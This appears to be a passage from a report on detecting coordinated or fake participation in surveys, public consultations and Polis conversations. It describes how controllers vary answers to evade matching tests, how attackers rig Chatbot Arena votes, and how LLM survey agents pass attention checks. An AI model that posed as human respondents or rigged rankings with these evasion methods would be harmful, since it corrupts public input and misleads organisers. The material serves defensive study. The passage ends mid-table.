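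They applied this rule to a collection of national surveys, and nearly one in five failed. The collection had 1,008 surveys from 154 countries and territories, with more than 1.2 million respondents, according to a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *can you trust international surveys* (2016).

The collection included surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, so Pew had a stake in the answer. Its president accepted that fraud is always possible (Dimock (2016), in *Data Quality Deserves an Honest Discussion*), but its methodologists rejected the rule (Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*). Kuriakose and Robbins had correctly noted that two people with a 95 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions will agree on all 100 less than 1 per cent of the time. Simmons, Mercer and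 colleagues pointed out that the same two people will agree on at least 85 of the questions more than 99 per cent of the time.

The simulation also relied on the special case where every question splits people evenly. Simmons and colleagues varied the splits and the length of the questionnaire, then examined real surveys they had little reason to suspect. The table gives the share of respondents who scored above 85 per cent. For the simulations and the random ANES samples, each with 1,000 respondents, this is the median share.

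| Data | Questions | Share above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, every question evenly split | 100 | 0% |
| Simulation, splits chosen at random | 20 | 91% |
| Simulation, splits chosen at random | 60 | 15% |
| ANES questions with two to four possible answers | 20 | 87% |
| ANES questions with two to four possible answers | 80 | 25% |
| Four Pew telephone polls in the US | about 30 to 50 | 12% to 39% |
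| Mormons in a Pew survey on religion | 41 | 39% |
| Jews in the same survey | 41 | 1% |

Short questionnaires, few possible answers, large samples and like-minded respondents all raise the number of close matches. The last two rows show how much the population matters, because both groups answered the same 41 questions. Simmons and colleagues warn that deleting respondents with high scores could bias a survey. In this survey, doing so would have removed far more Mormons than Jews.

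Robbins replied in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016). He wrote that 85 per cent was "not a magic number", that he and Kuriakose had never meant the test for all surveys, and that a flagged survey was not necessarily fraudulent. He accepted that Pew's religion survey was one such case. He also reported that the Arab Barometer, a survey project he directs, had used the program to find a small set of fabricated interviews in one country, and that another project had used it to discover that it had published the wrong data file.

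Pew was right about the fixed threshold. The program can still help someone who can question the interviewers afterwards, as the Arab Barometer's experience suggests. But neither side established how many of the flagged surveys contained fraud, so the rule's precision is unknown. Polis conversations also resemble the conditions in which Pew found the most false alarms, because each vote has three possible answers and the typical participant casts about thirty votes.

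### How many pairs match by chance?

A conversation with 332 participants contains 332 × 331 / 2 = 54,946 pairs. If everybody answers independently and any two people agree on a given statement with probability p, the expected number of pairs that agree on all of their s shared statements is 54,946 × p^s.

| Statements shared | Chance of agreeing on each | Expected pairs with identical votes |
|---|---|---|
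| 30 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.9 | about 2,300 |
| 8 | 0.6 | about 920 |
| 8 | 0.9 | about 23,700 |

In the first case, even one identical pair would be good evidence of copying, and twenty false identities with the same answers would produce 190 identical pairs. In the third case, those 190 would be added to 2,300 identical pairs among honest participants.

The rows with eight shared statements describe a conversation with the median numbers of votes and statements, in which each person votes on about 32 of 128 statements at random. The figure of 920 is too low because overlaps vary, and pairs that share only four or five statements match easily. If everyone votes on exactly 32 random statements, the expected number is about 1,600. Short sessions add more matches, and a quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session.

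Near matches are much more common than exact ones. With 30 shared statements and a 0.6 chance of agreement, about 83 pairs would match on more than 85 per cent of their votes. If all 30 statements split people in the same proportions, roughly a quarter of the honest participants would be in at least one such pair. Under Kuriakose and Robbins's rule, 5 per cent of participants in such pairs would be enough to condemn the survey.

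Calculating a p-value for each pair still produces many false alarms when there are many pairs. At a threshold of 0.01, about 550 of 54,946 independent pairs would look suspicious by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 5 per cent, the organiser would need a threshold of roughly one in a million. Silva and colleagues use 100,000 random draws, so their p-values cannot fall below about 0.00001, which is above that threshold. They also make no correction for multiple tests, and they warn that their combined scores are not calibrated p-values. These limits matter more for deciding whose votes to delete than for ranking accounts.

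### Why consensus hides copying

If we ignore passes, two people voting independently cast the same vote on a statement with probability a² + (1 − a)², where a is the share of people who agree with the statement. This probability is 0.6 when opinion splits about 72 to 28, and 0.9 when it splits about 95 to 5.

Gelauff found that 81.7 per cent of Polis statements drew more agreement than disagreement. This includes statements with a bare majority, so it doesn't mean that most splits are as lopsided as 95 to 5. The median participant agreed with 61.5 per cent of the statements they voted on, and at least one in ten agreed with all of them. In a conversation of 332 people, one in ten would be 33 people who never contradict one another, or 528 perfectly matching pairs, though some of these people will have voted only once or twice.

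The software probably makes this worse because it tends to show participants the same widely agreed statements, where matching votes are the weakest evidence of copying. Under its usual rule, a statement with ten "agree" votes is 121 times as likely to come up next as one with ten "disagree" votes, other things being equal. The rule also favours statements that separate the opinion groups, which has the opposite effect.

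Matches on unpopular answers are much stronger evidence of copying. A copied answer always matches the original, whereas an independent participant gives that answer only as often as other people do. If 95% of people agree with a statement and 5% disagree, a shared "agree" is about 1.05 times as likely under copying as under independence, and a shared "disagree" is 20 times as likely. Across statements with this split, thirty shared "agree" votes multiply to a factor of less than 5, while five shared "disagree" votes multiply to 3.2 million. A match on an evenly divided statement contributes a factor of 2 either way, so twenty such matches multiply to about a million.

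Suppose all 30 statements split 95 to 5. About 65 honest participants would vote with the majority every time, accounting for about 2,100 of the 2,300 pairs of participants with identical votes. Nobody could distinguish them from twenty false identities who also voted with the majority every time. If the twenty instead all voted against the majority on the same statement and with it on the other 29, they would stand out, because only three or four honest participants would cast that exact set of votes by chance.

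These factors multiply only if honest answers to different statements are independent, and they usually aren't. Someone who rejects one popular statement about immigration is likely to reject the next. Five shared unpopular votes are therefore much better evidence of coordination if they are on unrelated topics than if they are all on the same one. Honest blocs that vote alike are the main reason a match can't prove coordination.

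An organiser can allow for opinion camps by comparing people only with others in the same camp. But if twenty of the sixty people in a camp are false identities, they distort the baseline, as a large burst of arrivals does. Work on timing has also shown that a stricter baseline can weaken detection. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) reports that, across 26 labelled operations, null models that attributed more patterns to chance were better calibrated but separated coordinated pairs from others less strongly. The looser models' advantage in separating pairs may come partly from the benchmark, which sampled at most 100 posts from each control account on the relevant dates. As a result, one of the simplest models rated the same joint action as far more extreme for accounts in an operation than for ordinary ones.

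The organiser's opening statements are probably more useful than the statements participants add. In Gelauff's data, 29.4 per cent of votes on opening statements were "disagree", compared with 17.0 per cent on participants' statements.

Rarely seen statements can also help, because several particular people are unlikely to have all voted on the same one. If only 20 of 332 participants have voted on a statement, the chance that five particular people are all among them is about 1 in 2 million, provided that the software chose statements independently for each person. The overlap may be innocent if all five were online when the organiser approved the statement. If they took part on different days, it is worth checking whether somebody sent votes directly to the server instead of using the ordinary interface.

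### A controller who varies the answers

A search for identical rows fails if coordinated votes vary even a little. Suppose a controller gives twenty false identities the same 30 answers, then independently flips each identity's answers with a probability of 10 per cent each. Any two of these identities now agree on a statement with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the expected number of identical pairs falls from 190 to about half of one. About 67 of the 190 pairs would still match on more than 85 per cent of their votes, but about 80 pairs that include an honest participant would also match that closely if strangers agree with probability 0.6.

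A controller who cares about only a few statements is even harder to detect this way. If the identities all vote as instructed on three target statements and answer the other 27 at random, in the same proportions as everybody else, two of them will agree on 19.2 of the 30 statements on average, compared with 18 for two strangers. Individual pairs vary by about 2.7 either way, so no threshold separates coordinated pairs from strangers. If the organiser publishes results while voting is still open, the controller can copy the proportions from them.

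Jahn and colleagues argue that accounts that hide their coordination by voting honestly most of the time have little influence. In their simulation, 100 boosters who acted together on three-quarters of the posts reduced the share of correct majority decisions to 81 per cent. When they acted together on a tenth of the posts, the share was still 97.6 per cent. But these figures count every post equally, and the controller in the example loses nothing by voting like everybody else on 27 statements that don't matter to them.

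Such a controller may still be detectable from where the sessions end. Through the ordinary interface, an identity has to vote on whatever the software offers until a target comes up, and an impatient controller may stop soon after the last target. If 332 people ended their sessions at random points, each of 128 statements would be the last vote of two or three participants on average, so twenty sessions that end on the same statement are worth investigating. This check needs only the vote history. The controller can remove this pattern too by adding a random number of votes after the last target, which takes a minute or two per identity.

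## What can technical records show about people who take part only once?

A controller who varies the answers and staggers the sessions leaves few traces in the votes. But to use forty false identities, the controller must still connect to the website forty times, each time through a device and an internet provider, and may also need forty email addresses. Social media platforms routinely record such details and use them to link accounts with the same owner. The organiser of a one-off exercise has only the records from each participant's single visit.

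### Which records exist

| Record | Does a one-off exercise have it? | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Rarely, because anyone who registers at all does so that day | Batches of accounts created together | Honest newcomers look suspicious, and attackers can buy old accounts |
| Past activity | Rarely, though a survey company may have a panel member's history | A sudden change of behaviour | Most honest participants have no history either |
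| IP address | Usually, on the server, for a limited time | Many responses through one connection | Households and schools share a connection, and attackers can rent many |
| Device fingerprint | Only if the software collects it | Several identities on one device | Identical laptops look like one device |
| Email domain | Only if participants give an address | Throwaway addresses | Privacy-conscious people use them too |
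| Referral link | Sometimes | Which website or partner brought a burst of arrivals | Many apps don't pass it on, and a script can fake it |
| Payment account | Only if the organiser pays participants | Several identities that collect money in one place | Couples share accounts, and payments from outsiders don't appear |

Most participants are new, so account age and past activity are among the least useful records here, though they are among the most useful on social media. The main exception is survey panels, but their members' history belongs to the survey company, so the organiser has to ask for it.

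An IP address is the number a server sends its reply to when somebody opens a web page. It identifies a connection rather than a person. A home router normally gives everyone in the house the same public address, a school may do so for hundreds of pupils, and mobile networks often place many unrelated customers behind one. One person also commonly appears under several addresses, for example by answering on home wifi and again over a mobile network. Some companies sell access to large numbers of ordinary home connections, so each false identity can have its own address.

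Treating a shared address as a reason to look closer is safer than accepting only one response per address. That rule would reject three responses from a family of four sharing one address and 29 from a class of thirty, but none from an attacker with forty rented connections. Public registries list which organisation holds each block of addresses. Thirty responses from a university are easier to explain than thirty from a data centre, although people who use a virtual private network, a service that relays their traffic through its own servers, may appear to be in a data centre.

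A device fingerprint combines details that a browser reveals to websites, such as its version, language, time zone, screen size and fonts. None of these is unusual alone, but the combination may be. As with matching votes, how unusual a fingerprint must be before a match deserves attention depends on the number of pairs of participants. If two strangers have the same fingerprint with probability 1 in 500, a conversation with 332 participants will have about 110 matching pairs by chance. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the expected number is about 0.5, and a match deserves attention. Two phones of the same popular model are much more likely to match than two home computers with unusual settings.

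When two participants match on both address and fingerprint, the evidence from the two matches can be multiplied only if the matches are independent. This holds for strangers in different towns, but not for pupils whose school gives them all the same laptop and the same connection, because the school's setup causes both matches.

Email addresses have helped researchers detect fraudulent responses. *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses* describes a survey of people with long COVID that received a flood of automated responses. The research team reacted within 24 hours but still had thousands of responses to sort. It looked for suspicious names and email addresses, checked when each respondent had finished and how quickly, and then wrote code to apply the same criteria to every response. Other teams had found that reviewing email patterns by hand was slow but one of the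 most effective methods.

An organiser who uses a simple form may have almost no technical records. *Perceptions and Interest in Healthy Longevity Medicine Among Adults in Nigeria* describes a Google Forms survey that gave the researchers no IP addresses or response times. They analysed 400 responses after screening with attention checks, timestamps and a search for empty submissions. They acknowledge that one person could have answered several times undetected by using different email addresses.

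### The UK consultation on smoking and vaping

The best-documented case of technical records exposing a campaign comes from a much larger exercise, a UK government consultation in October 2023. It asked the public whether to end tobacco sales to everyone born on or after 1 January 2009, and how to discourage young people from vaping. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of the tobacco industry's arguments, counts 71 questions. A related study, *The tobacco industry at the health–environment nexus*, reports that four of them concerned disposable vapes. Respondents could also write up to 300 words in each of 27 text boxes. They could skip most questions but had to declare any links to the tobacco industry.

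*Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports on a UK government consultation that received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. Officials state that automated programs "unambiguously" submitted 90,835 of them, or 76 per cent. They excluded these and analysed the other 27,921, which came from 27,025 individuals and 896 organisations.

Officials gave three reasons for excluding the responses. The data did not fit the route a person would have followed when completing the form by hand, many of the responses were duplicates, and the responses had arrived at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses. The government did not publish the number of addresses or the rate.

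The UK government may have noticed the problem early. On the day the consultation closed, it announced "roughly 25,000 responses" in *Plans progressed to create a smokefree generation*, far fewer than the total it later reported. Officials had probably set the automated responses aside by then, unless most arrived in the final hours.

Three years later, in October 2026, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published the details in a short paper in the journal *Tobacco Control*, based on the government's reports and a Freedom of Information request. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on the paper, none of the 90,835 responses contained any free text. All but two answered only three questions. More than 99.9 per cent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and the respondents said they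 had heard about the consultation through social media.

IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* states instead that all but two chose the same option. By Bot Mutiny's figures, up to about 90 of the 90,833 three-question responses could have chosen a different option. The difference hardly affects the result, but "all but two" seems to describe how many questions the programs answered, not how they voted.

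Excluding the automated responses reversed the result. Maani and Gilmore calculate that if officials had counted every response, 81.3 per cent of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes. Of the 27,921 remaining respondents, 79.6 per cent supported them. These figures are consistent if the other 20.4 per cent, about 5,700 respondents, were opponents, because adding roughly 90,800 automated opponents gives 81.3 per cent of the full total. The government went ahead with a ban.

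Nobody outside the health department can check how many honest people it excluded by mistake. The department first refused a request for all the responses because of the cost. It then refused a narrower request, saying that metadata and demographic data were exempt under sections 24 and 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which cover national security and law enforcement. It eventually released a summary table and a file of the excluded responses' content. Maani and Gilmore could therefore read the excluded responses but could not see the evidence that programs had submitted them.

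The department's conclusion is still very likely correct for most of the 90,835 responses. Identical answers to three questions would prove little on their own. A shared address can also be innocent, since a vape shop that handed its customers a tablet would have sent short, identical, hostile responses from one connection. But customers using the real form would have followed its normal route, and a few shops could not have produced tens of thousands of responses.

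It remains unknown who sent these responses. Maani and Gilmore thought their scale and uniform direction suggested a coordinated campaign, which they compare with earlier efforts by the tobacco industry. Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) notes that the two could not establish who organised it or exactly what it was for. IP addresses can show that many responses came through the same connections, but not who paid for the work.

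### Did AI write the responses?

Several headlines about the paper blamed artificial intelligence. IBTimes UK also reported that the responses contained "heavily duplicated wording", but the government wrote only that responses were duplicated. The excluded responses had no free text in which wording could be duplicated. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka botları İngiltere'deki elektronik sigara yasağı anketini manipüle etmeye çalıştı*, a Turkish report whose headline also blames AI bots, confirms that they all consisted of multiple-choice answers.

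Bot Mutiny says that *The Guardian* described the responses as AI, but that the paper does not state what technology produced them. Maani and Gilmore call the episode "automated interference". The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) refers to bots and automated responses without mentioning AI.

A short script can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times, and programmers could write such scripts long before language models existed. A chatbot may have written the script, but no published evidence points to it. AI is more likely to have written responses to a European tobacco consultation. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) reports that a tool from the tobacco company generated many of them, though the extent of manipulation in European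 consultations is disputed.

The officials caught a crude program that was not designed to resemble a person. The case would be encouraging evidence about detection in 2026 if language models had written 90,835 varied and plausible comments and officials had caught them all.

### Would thirty responses have left the same traces?

Much of the evidence in the UK case came from the size of the campaign. Spread evenly over 56 days, 90,835 responses would have arrived one every 53 seconds. Even if the sender had used 1,000 IP addresses, about 91 forms would have come from each, more than any household would submit. A campaign of thirty responses over the same period would average about one every two days, and if three came from each of ten connections, they would look like responses from ten families.

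Looking for matching answers would not have exposed thirty responses either. If strangers agree on each question with probability 0.6, about 11,900 pairs of participants in a consultation of 332 people would give the same three answers by chance.

A form with 68 of 71 questions left blank is more unusual, but somebody who cares only about disposable vapes might submit one. Automated respondents also don't always leave blanks. In *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys*, suspected bots skipped 5 per cent of the questions on average and probable humans 13 per cent. A rule that flagged nearly empty forms, based on the UK case, would have been counterproductive there.

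The check on the route through the form examines each response separately, so it could work for a campaign of any size. The department has not explained what was wrong with the data. The program may have sent its answers straight to the server and left out something the form would have required, such as the declaration about the tobacco industry. Thirty responses sent the same way would also have failed the check.

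Somebody who needs only thirty responses doesn't need a program to submit them. At two minutes per form, one person can fill in all thirty by hand in an hour, following the normal route through each form, or submit one every other day to avoid a visible burst. Some technical traces might remain if the person takes little care, for example by sending all thirty forms from one laptop on one connection. An organiser with IP addresses and device fingerprints would then have a good chance of noticing, unless the laptop is one of several identical ones in a school.

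Thirty extra opponents would have raised the opposition in the UK consultation by about 0.1 percentage points, so nobody had much reason to add them. In a median-sized Polis conversation, they would be 9 per cent of the participants. Small campaigns, which would be the hardest to find in technical records, are therefore most worthwhile in the small exercises that many organisers run.

The health department told *The Guardian* that its controls "worked effectively in this case". That seems right for the 90,835 responses it found. But Maani warned the newspaper that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". The 27,921 responses that officials kept may include some from a more careful campaign, and catching the crude one doesn't show whether they do.

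### Real names in Southern California

A campaign can also use the names of real people instead of false identities. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air pollution authority for much of the Los Angeles region, voted on two rules intended to shift buyers from gas-powered furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have introduced fees starting at $100 for a gas furnace and $50 for a gas water heater. The agency usually receives only a handful of comments on a meeting item. This time it received tens of thousands of emails in opposition, and the board rejected the rules.

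According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*, more than 20,000 of the comments came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign and did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for it. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but the agency's spokeswoman would not comment. The rules also had easily identified opponents, including almost 40 local governments by Klink's count.

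The volume made staff suspicious. The agency's cybersecurity team contacted a few of the people named as senders and asked whether they had written the comments or authorised somebody else to send them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three out of five is very little evidence about 20,000 comments. Even if the five had been a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of senders who were unaware of their messages would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. People who had never heard of the letters may also have been more or less likely to reply than the others. The agency judged that it had too few answers to draw a firm conclusion.

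Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, suggested that the three might have forgotten because nearly a year had passed, which is possible for someone who once clicked a button under a prepared letter. He also denied that AI had written the letters in this campaign, but said that clients were using the tool to write letters in other campaigns. In an earlier article, he had described outreach to more than half a million people from the company's "database of advocates". If that is accurate, at most one in 25 of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 messages, which a genuine campaign could plausibly achieve.

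Better technical records at the agency would probably not have settled the matter. A search for the senders would find real residents with real addresses, and their email accounts might be many years old. If CiviClick sent the emails from its own servers, they would all come from the same few IP addresses, whether or not residents had read and approved them. The UK department could treat the same pattern as suspicious because its respondents were supposed to fill in the form themselves.

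The main question is whether each person agreed to the message that carried their name. CiviClick may have evidence of this, such as a log showing who opened the letter and pressed send. Clevinger, citing confidentiality agreements, declined to explain in detail how the comments were generated or how the company found and contacted people. The agency therefore had no better option than to ask the people themselves. It would have learned more by contacting a larger random sample within days.

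Stolen names would work equally well in a value-elicitation exercise that asks for a name and postcode. Checking them against the electoral register would expose invented people, but not the use of real people's details copied from a customer list. A single-use link sent to each person's email account or postal address is harder to abuse, because the attacker needs access to the message as well as the name.

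### Keeping records and promising anonymity

Ireland held a consultation on nicotine products at almost the same time as the UK, from November 2023 to January 2024, and received 15,821 responses. It was meant only for residents of Ireland, but the department responsible accepted people's word that they lived there, and a US lobbying group with links to the tobacco industry had publicised it. The Irish Times' *vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024) quotes the department as saying that it had not collected identifying information, so "it was not possible to identify any responses as being fraudulent".

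The department could still have looked for bursts of identical responses, which requires no names or addresses. But it could not tell whether a burst came from one connection or a thousand. If a firm did pay people to respond, as the headline suggests, the payments would be in the firm's accounts, not in the department's data.

Organisers have good reasons to collect few technical records. People may not say what they think about their employer, the police or their religion if the organiser can trace the answer to them. Those with unpopular views have the most to fear, and driving them away also distorts the result. European data-protection law gives political opinions special protection and often treats IP addresses as personal data. An organiser may be unable to keep a promise of anonymity if its server stores an IP address beside every vote.

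Organisers can reduce the conflict by storing a code instead of each IP address. A hash function always converts the same address into the same code, so repeated use remains visible. Hashing alone provides little protection, because the older type of IP address, which is still common, has only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. A computer that hashes a million of them per second can produce the complete list of codes in about 72 minutes, and anyone with the list can look up the address behind each code. Organisers can prevent this by including a secret key in the calculation. Once they delete every copy of the key, nobody can produce the list.

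Coded addresses have two drawbacks. They don't show whether a connection belongs to a school or a data centre, so the organiser has to record the type of network before discarding the original address. They can also identify groups in a small exercise. If twelve responses have the same code and mention the same workplace, the employer can guess who wrote them. The organiser should therefore keep the codes and the answers in separate files, and combine them only to examine a specific suspicion.

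Deleting the records after a fixed period also protects participants, but the period has to suit the exercise. A Polis conversation of median length lasts 11.1 days, so Extinction Rebellion's 14-day limit would give its organiser less than three days after the close to examine the earliest arrivals. In an eight-week consultation like the UK's, the records from the first six weeks would be gone before it ended, so the organiser would have to check for shared connections while people were still taking part.

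Codes could also have made the UK exclusions easier to verify. A table of excluded responses per coded address would have let Maani and Gilmore test the claim about a small number of addresses without learning whose they were. But a future attacker could also have used the table to estimate roughly how many addresses were too few to avoid detection.

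## Can a single participant's answers be recognised as abnormal?

An organiser whose technical records show nothing unusual can still examine the answers. One method is to compare participants with each other and look for those who are too alike. Another, called anomaly detection, is to take one participant at a time and estimate how often an honest person would answer that way. The analyst models normal answers, calculates how unlikely each participant's answers are under the model, and flags the participants whose answers are least likely. In principle, this could expose a false identity even if the other participants in the scheme vote quite differently.

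### Scoring one person's answers

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by a team from Google and four universities, describes a test of this kind for votes. The analyst uses past votes to estimate how likely an honest participant is to give each answer, then multiplies the probabilities of all the answers that one participant gave. The product, L, is the likelihood of the whole set. The anomaly score is

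T = −2 ln L

so rarer sets of answers get higher scores. The analyst then simulates many honest participants from the same probabilities. The p-value is the share of simulated participants who score at least as high as the real one, and the team flagged anyone with a p-value below 0.01.

Suppose that 90, 80 and 50 per cent of people agree with three statements. Someone who agrees with all three has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 and a score of 2.0. Someone who disagrees with the first two and agrees with the third has a likelihood of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 and a score of 9.2. Disagreeing with all three gives the same score, so two per cent of honest participants would score that high, and the test would therefore not flag this person.

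With a threshold of 0.01, the test should wrongly flag about three of 312 honest participants. The real number is probably higher, because the calculation treats related answers as independent.

A rare set of answers can also be sincere. In a consultation on farming, the only vegan may well get a higher abnormality score than any of twenty false identities that mostly vote with the majority. People who side with the majority on everything get the lowest scores, so the test will never flag them.

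### Why thirty votes say less than three thousand

An analyst who has some idea of how manipulators answer can use a likelihood ratio instead. This is the probability of the answers if the participant is a manipulator, divided by their probability if the participant is honest. When both sets of probabilities are known, no other test catches more manipulators at the same rate of false alarms (the Neyman–Pearson lemma).

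For example, suppose honest participants vote against the majority 20 per cent of the time and false identities do so 30 per cent of the time. Each minority vote then multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and each majority vote multiplies it by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. A typical false identity with 30 votes casts nine minority votes and 21 majority votes, which gives 1.5⁹ × 0.875²¹, or about 2.3. The table shows the results for longer records.

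| Votes by one participant | Typical likelihood ratio for a false identity | False identities caught if 1% of honest people are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.3 | about 16% |
| 300 | about 4,700 | about 94% |
| 3,000 | more than 10³⁶ | nearly all |

With 30 votes, the false identity casts on average three more minority votes than an honest participant, but honest participants' counts typically vary by about 2.2 either way. With 3,000 votes, the difference is 300 and the variation is only about 22, because the difference grows in proportion to the number of votes while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

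If 20 of 332 participants are false identities, any given participant has a 6 per cent chance of being false before anyone looks at the votes. A likelihood ratio of 2.3 raises that chance to 13 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent would take about 200 votes from that participant, but the most active conversation in Gelauff's Polis data averaged only 131 per participant. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of honest participants would catch about three of the twenty false identities, along with about three honest people.

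Longer records would not help the test tell false identities from honest dissenters. Suppose one in ten honest participants also votes against the majority 30 per cent of the time because they disagree with most people. With 3,000 votes from each participant, the test would flag nearly all of the 20 false identities and nearly all of these 31 dissenters.

A controller who dictates only three votes per identity, and casts the rest in the same proportions as everyone else, leaves even less evidence. If opinion on those three statements is evenly divided, each dictated vote doubles the ratio and the other votes don't change it, so it stays at about 8 however long the session lasts. About 39 of 312 honest participants would cast the same three votes by chance, and the organiser would have to know which three statements to examine.

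### Tests on Chatbot Arena

Two studies from 2025 tested detectors like these on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model i beats model j depends on the difference between their ratings, Q:

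P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/s))

The constant s sets the scale. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a motive to cheat. Hiding the models' names is supposed to prevent this, but the Google and university team could recognise a chosen model from its answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy for most of the models it tested.

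Both studies added simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones and did not alter the live ranking. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, and moving the model in 129th place up four places took 381. These figures include only the votes the attacker cast after recognising the target model. Because that model seldom comes up, the attacker had to submit 206,000 requests to cast the 3,127 votes.

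*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) counts every vote, whether or not the target model was involved. It reports that more efficient strategies can improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. In an idealised test with 20,000 added votes, just over 1 per cent of the existing total, a simple strategy raised models by about four places on average, and the more efficient strategies raised them by about ten. Another 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gain by only about one place.

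These were simulations, and the site's operators said they knew of no real attempt. However, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) showed in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that the site's checks for automated users might not have stopped one. They used a program to submit requests and votes to the live site, voting only for ties to avoid favouring any model.

### Which defences worked?

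Min and colleagues tested three defences. The simplest suspended anyone who cast the same vote many times in a row. It removed 80 per cent of the gain made by a simulated attacker who voted that way, but it does nothing against an attacker who varies the votes.

They also tried the likelihood test, which detected an attacker who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, as well as one of the efficient strategies. When an attacker using that efficient strategy mixed in some ordinary votes, the detection rate fell to 20 per cent and the attacker kept more than 85 per cent of the gain. Another of their efficient strategies was hard to detect even without ordinary votes mixed in.

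The remaining defence checked individual votes rather than users. If past ratings gave one model more than a set chance of winning, the filter discarded any vote for its opponent. With the limit at 70 per cent, the efficient strategies still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten at 90 per cent. The filter also discards honest votes. If three-quarters of honest voters prefer model A to model B, the 70 per cent limit removes the votes of the other quarter, and B appears to have no supporters. In a value-elicitation exercise, the same rule would delete the minority opinions that the organiser set out to collect.

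The Google and university team found the same weakness in the likelihood test, because an attacker could avoid detection by following the public ranking whenever the target was absent. They proposed adding random errors to the published ratings, so that an attacker who relied on the false ranking would vote differently from honest users. Larger errors made detection easier but the ranking less useful. The organiser of a public consultation could hardly publish false interim results, but it could withhold the real ones until voting closes.

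The team did not expect any of this to stop an attacker with enough money to hire many real voters. They aimed to make an attack expensive, and modelled its cost as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_preparation

Here N is the number of actions, m is the number that one account can perform without being stopped, and the brackets mean rounding up. The three c terms are the costs of an account, of an action, and of preparing the attack. With no defences, preparation cost about $440, which was nearly all of the total. Logins raise the cost of an account, rate limits lower m, and puzzles raise the cost of each action. If an exercise allows one response per account, m is 1 and the attacker needs a separate account for every response, so the total depends heavily on the price of an account.

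More fundamentally, disagreeing with others about values is weak evidence that someone is cheating, because careful people can disagree widely even about the quality of a chatbot's answers. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to rate such answers to open-ended questions, with unlimited time and clear guidelines. Their agreement never exceeded 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

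### Survey agents and attention checks

Questions about values have no right answers, but organisers can add attention checks, which are questions with a known correct response, such as an instruction to select "disagree". Survey companies use them to remove simple scripts that choose at random and people who click without reading.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a survey agent that passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. The agent had an invented age, income, education and home state in each run, and it kept a record of its earlier answers. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

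The answers from Westwood's agent were also consistent with one another. The average monthly rent it reported rose from $591 for the poorest invented respondents to $2,154 for the richest. Invented respondents over 65 said they had children but spent no time at their children's sports events, apparently because the children would be adults. Some answers were odd. The agent correctly named 74.8 per cent of state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistic for a typical person, and it refused to endorse two statements in a questionnaire about the desire for chaos. But state capitals would be a poor test for individuals, since the agent's score ranged from 30 per cent for invented respondents with the least education to 95.5 per cent for those with postgraduate degrees.

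Westwood mostly used a commercial model. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on three small models that anybody can download and run on one computer with a good graphics card. Across 600 runs, the agents passed the attention checks on both the text page and the image page every time. One reason may be that a web page's code typically identifies each question, the type of answer and the available options, so an agent doesn't need to work out what is on the screen. Panda and colleagues propose obscuring this information, but this could cause problems for blind participants whose screen readers rely on it.

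Attention checks were designed to catch people who don't read the question. A survey agent always processes the whole question, so passing the check is no longer evidence that the respondent is human.

### Nine agents and no universal check

Other checks are based on how the respondent uses the page. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on a survey about artificial intelligence that 3,242 people in the United States had already completed. Each agent took the survey 40 times. Three agents used only freely available software, two combined free software with commercial models, and four were commercial products.

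| Check | Agents caught in every run | Range for the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, a service that detects automated traffic | 0 of 9 | 0% |
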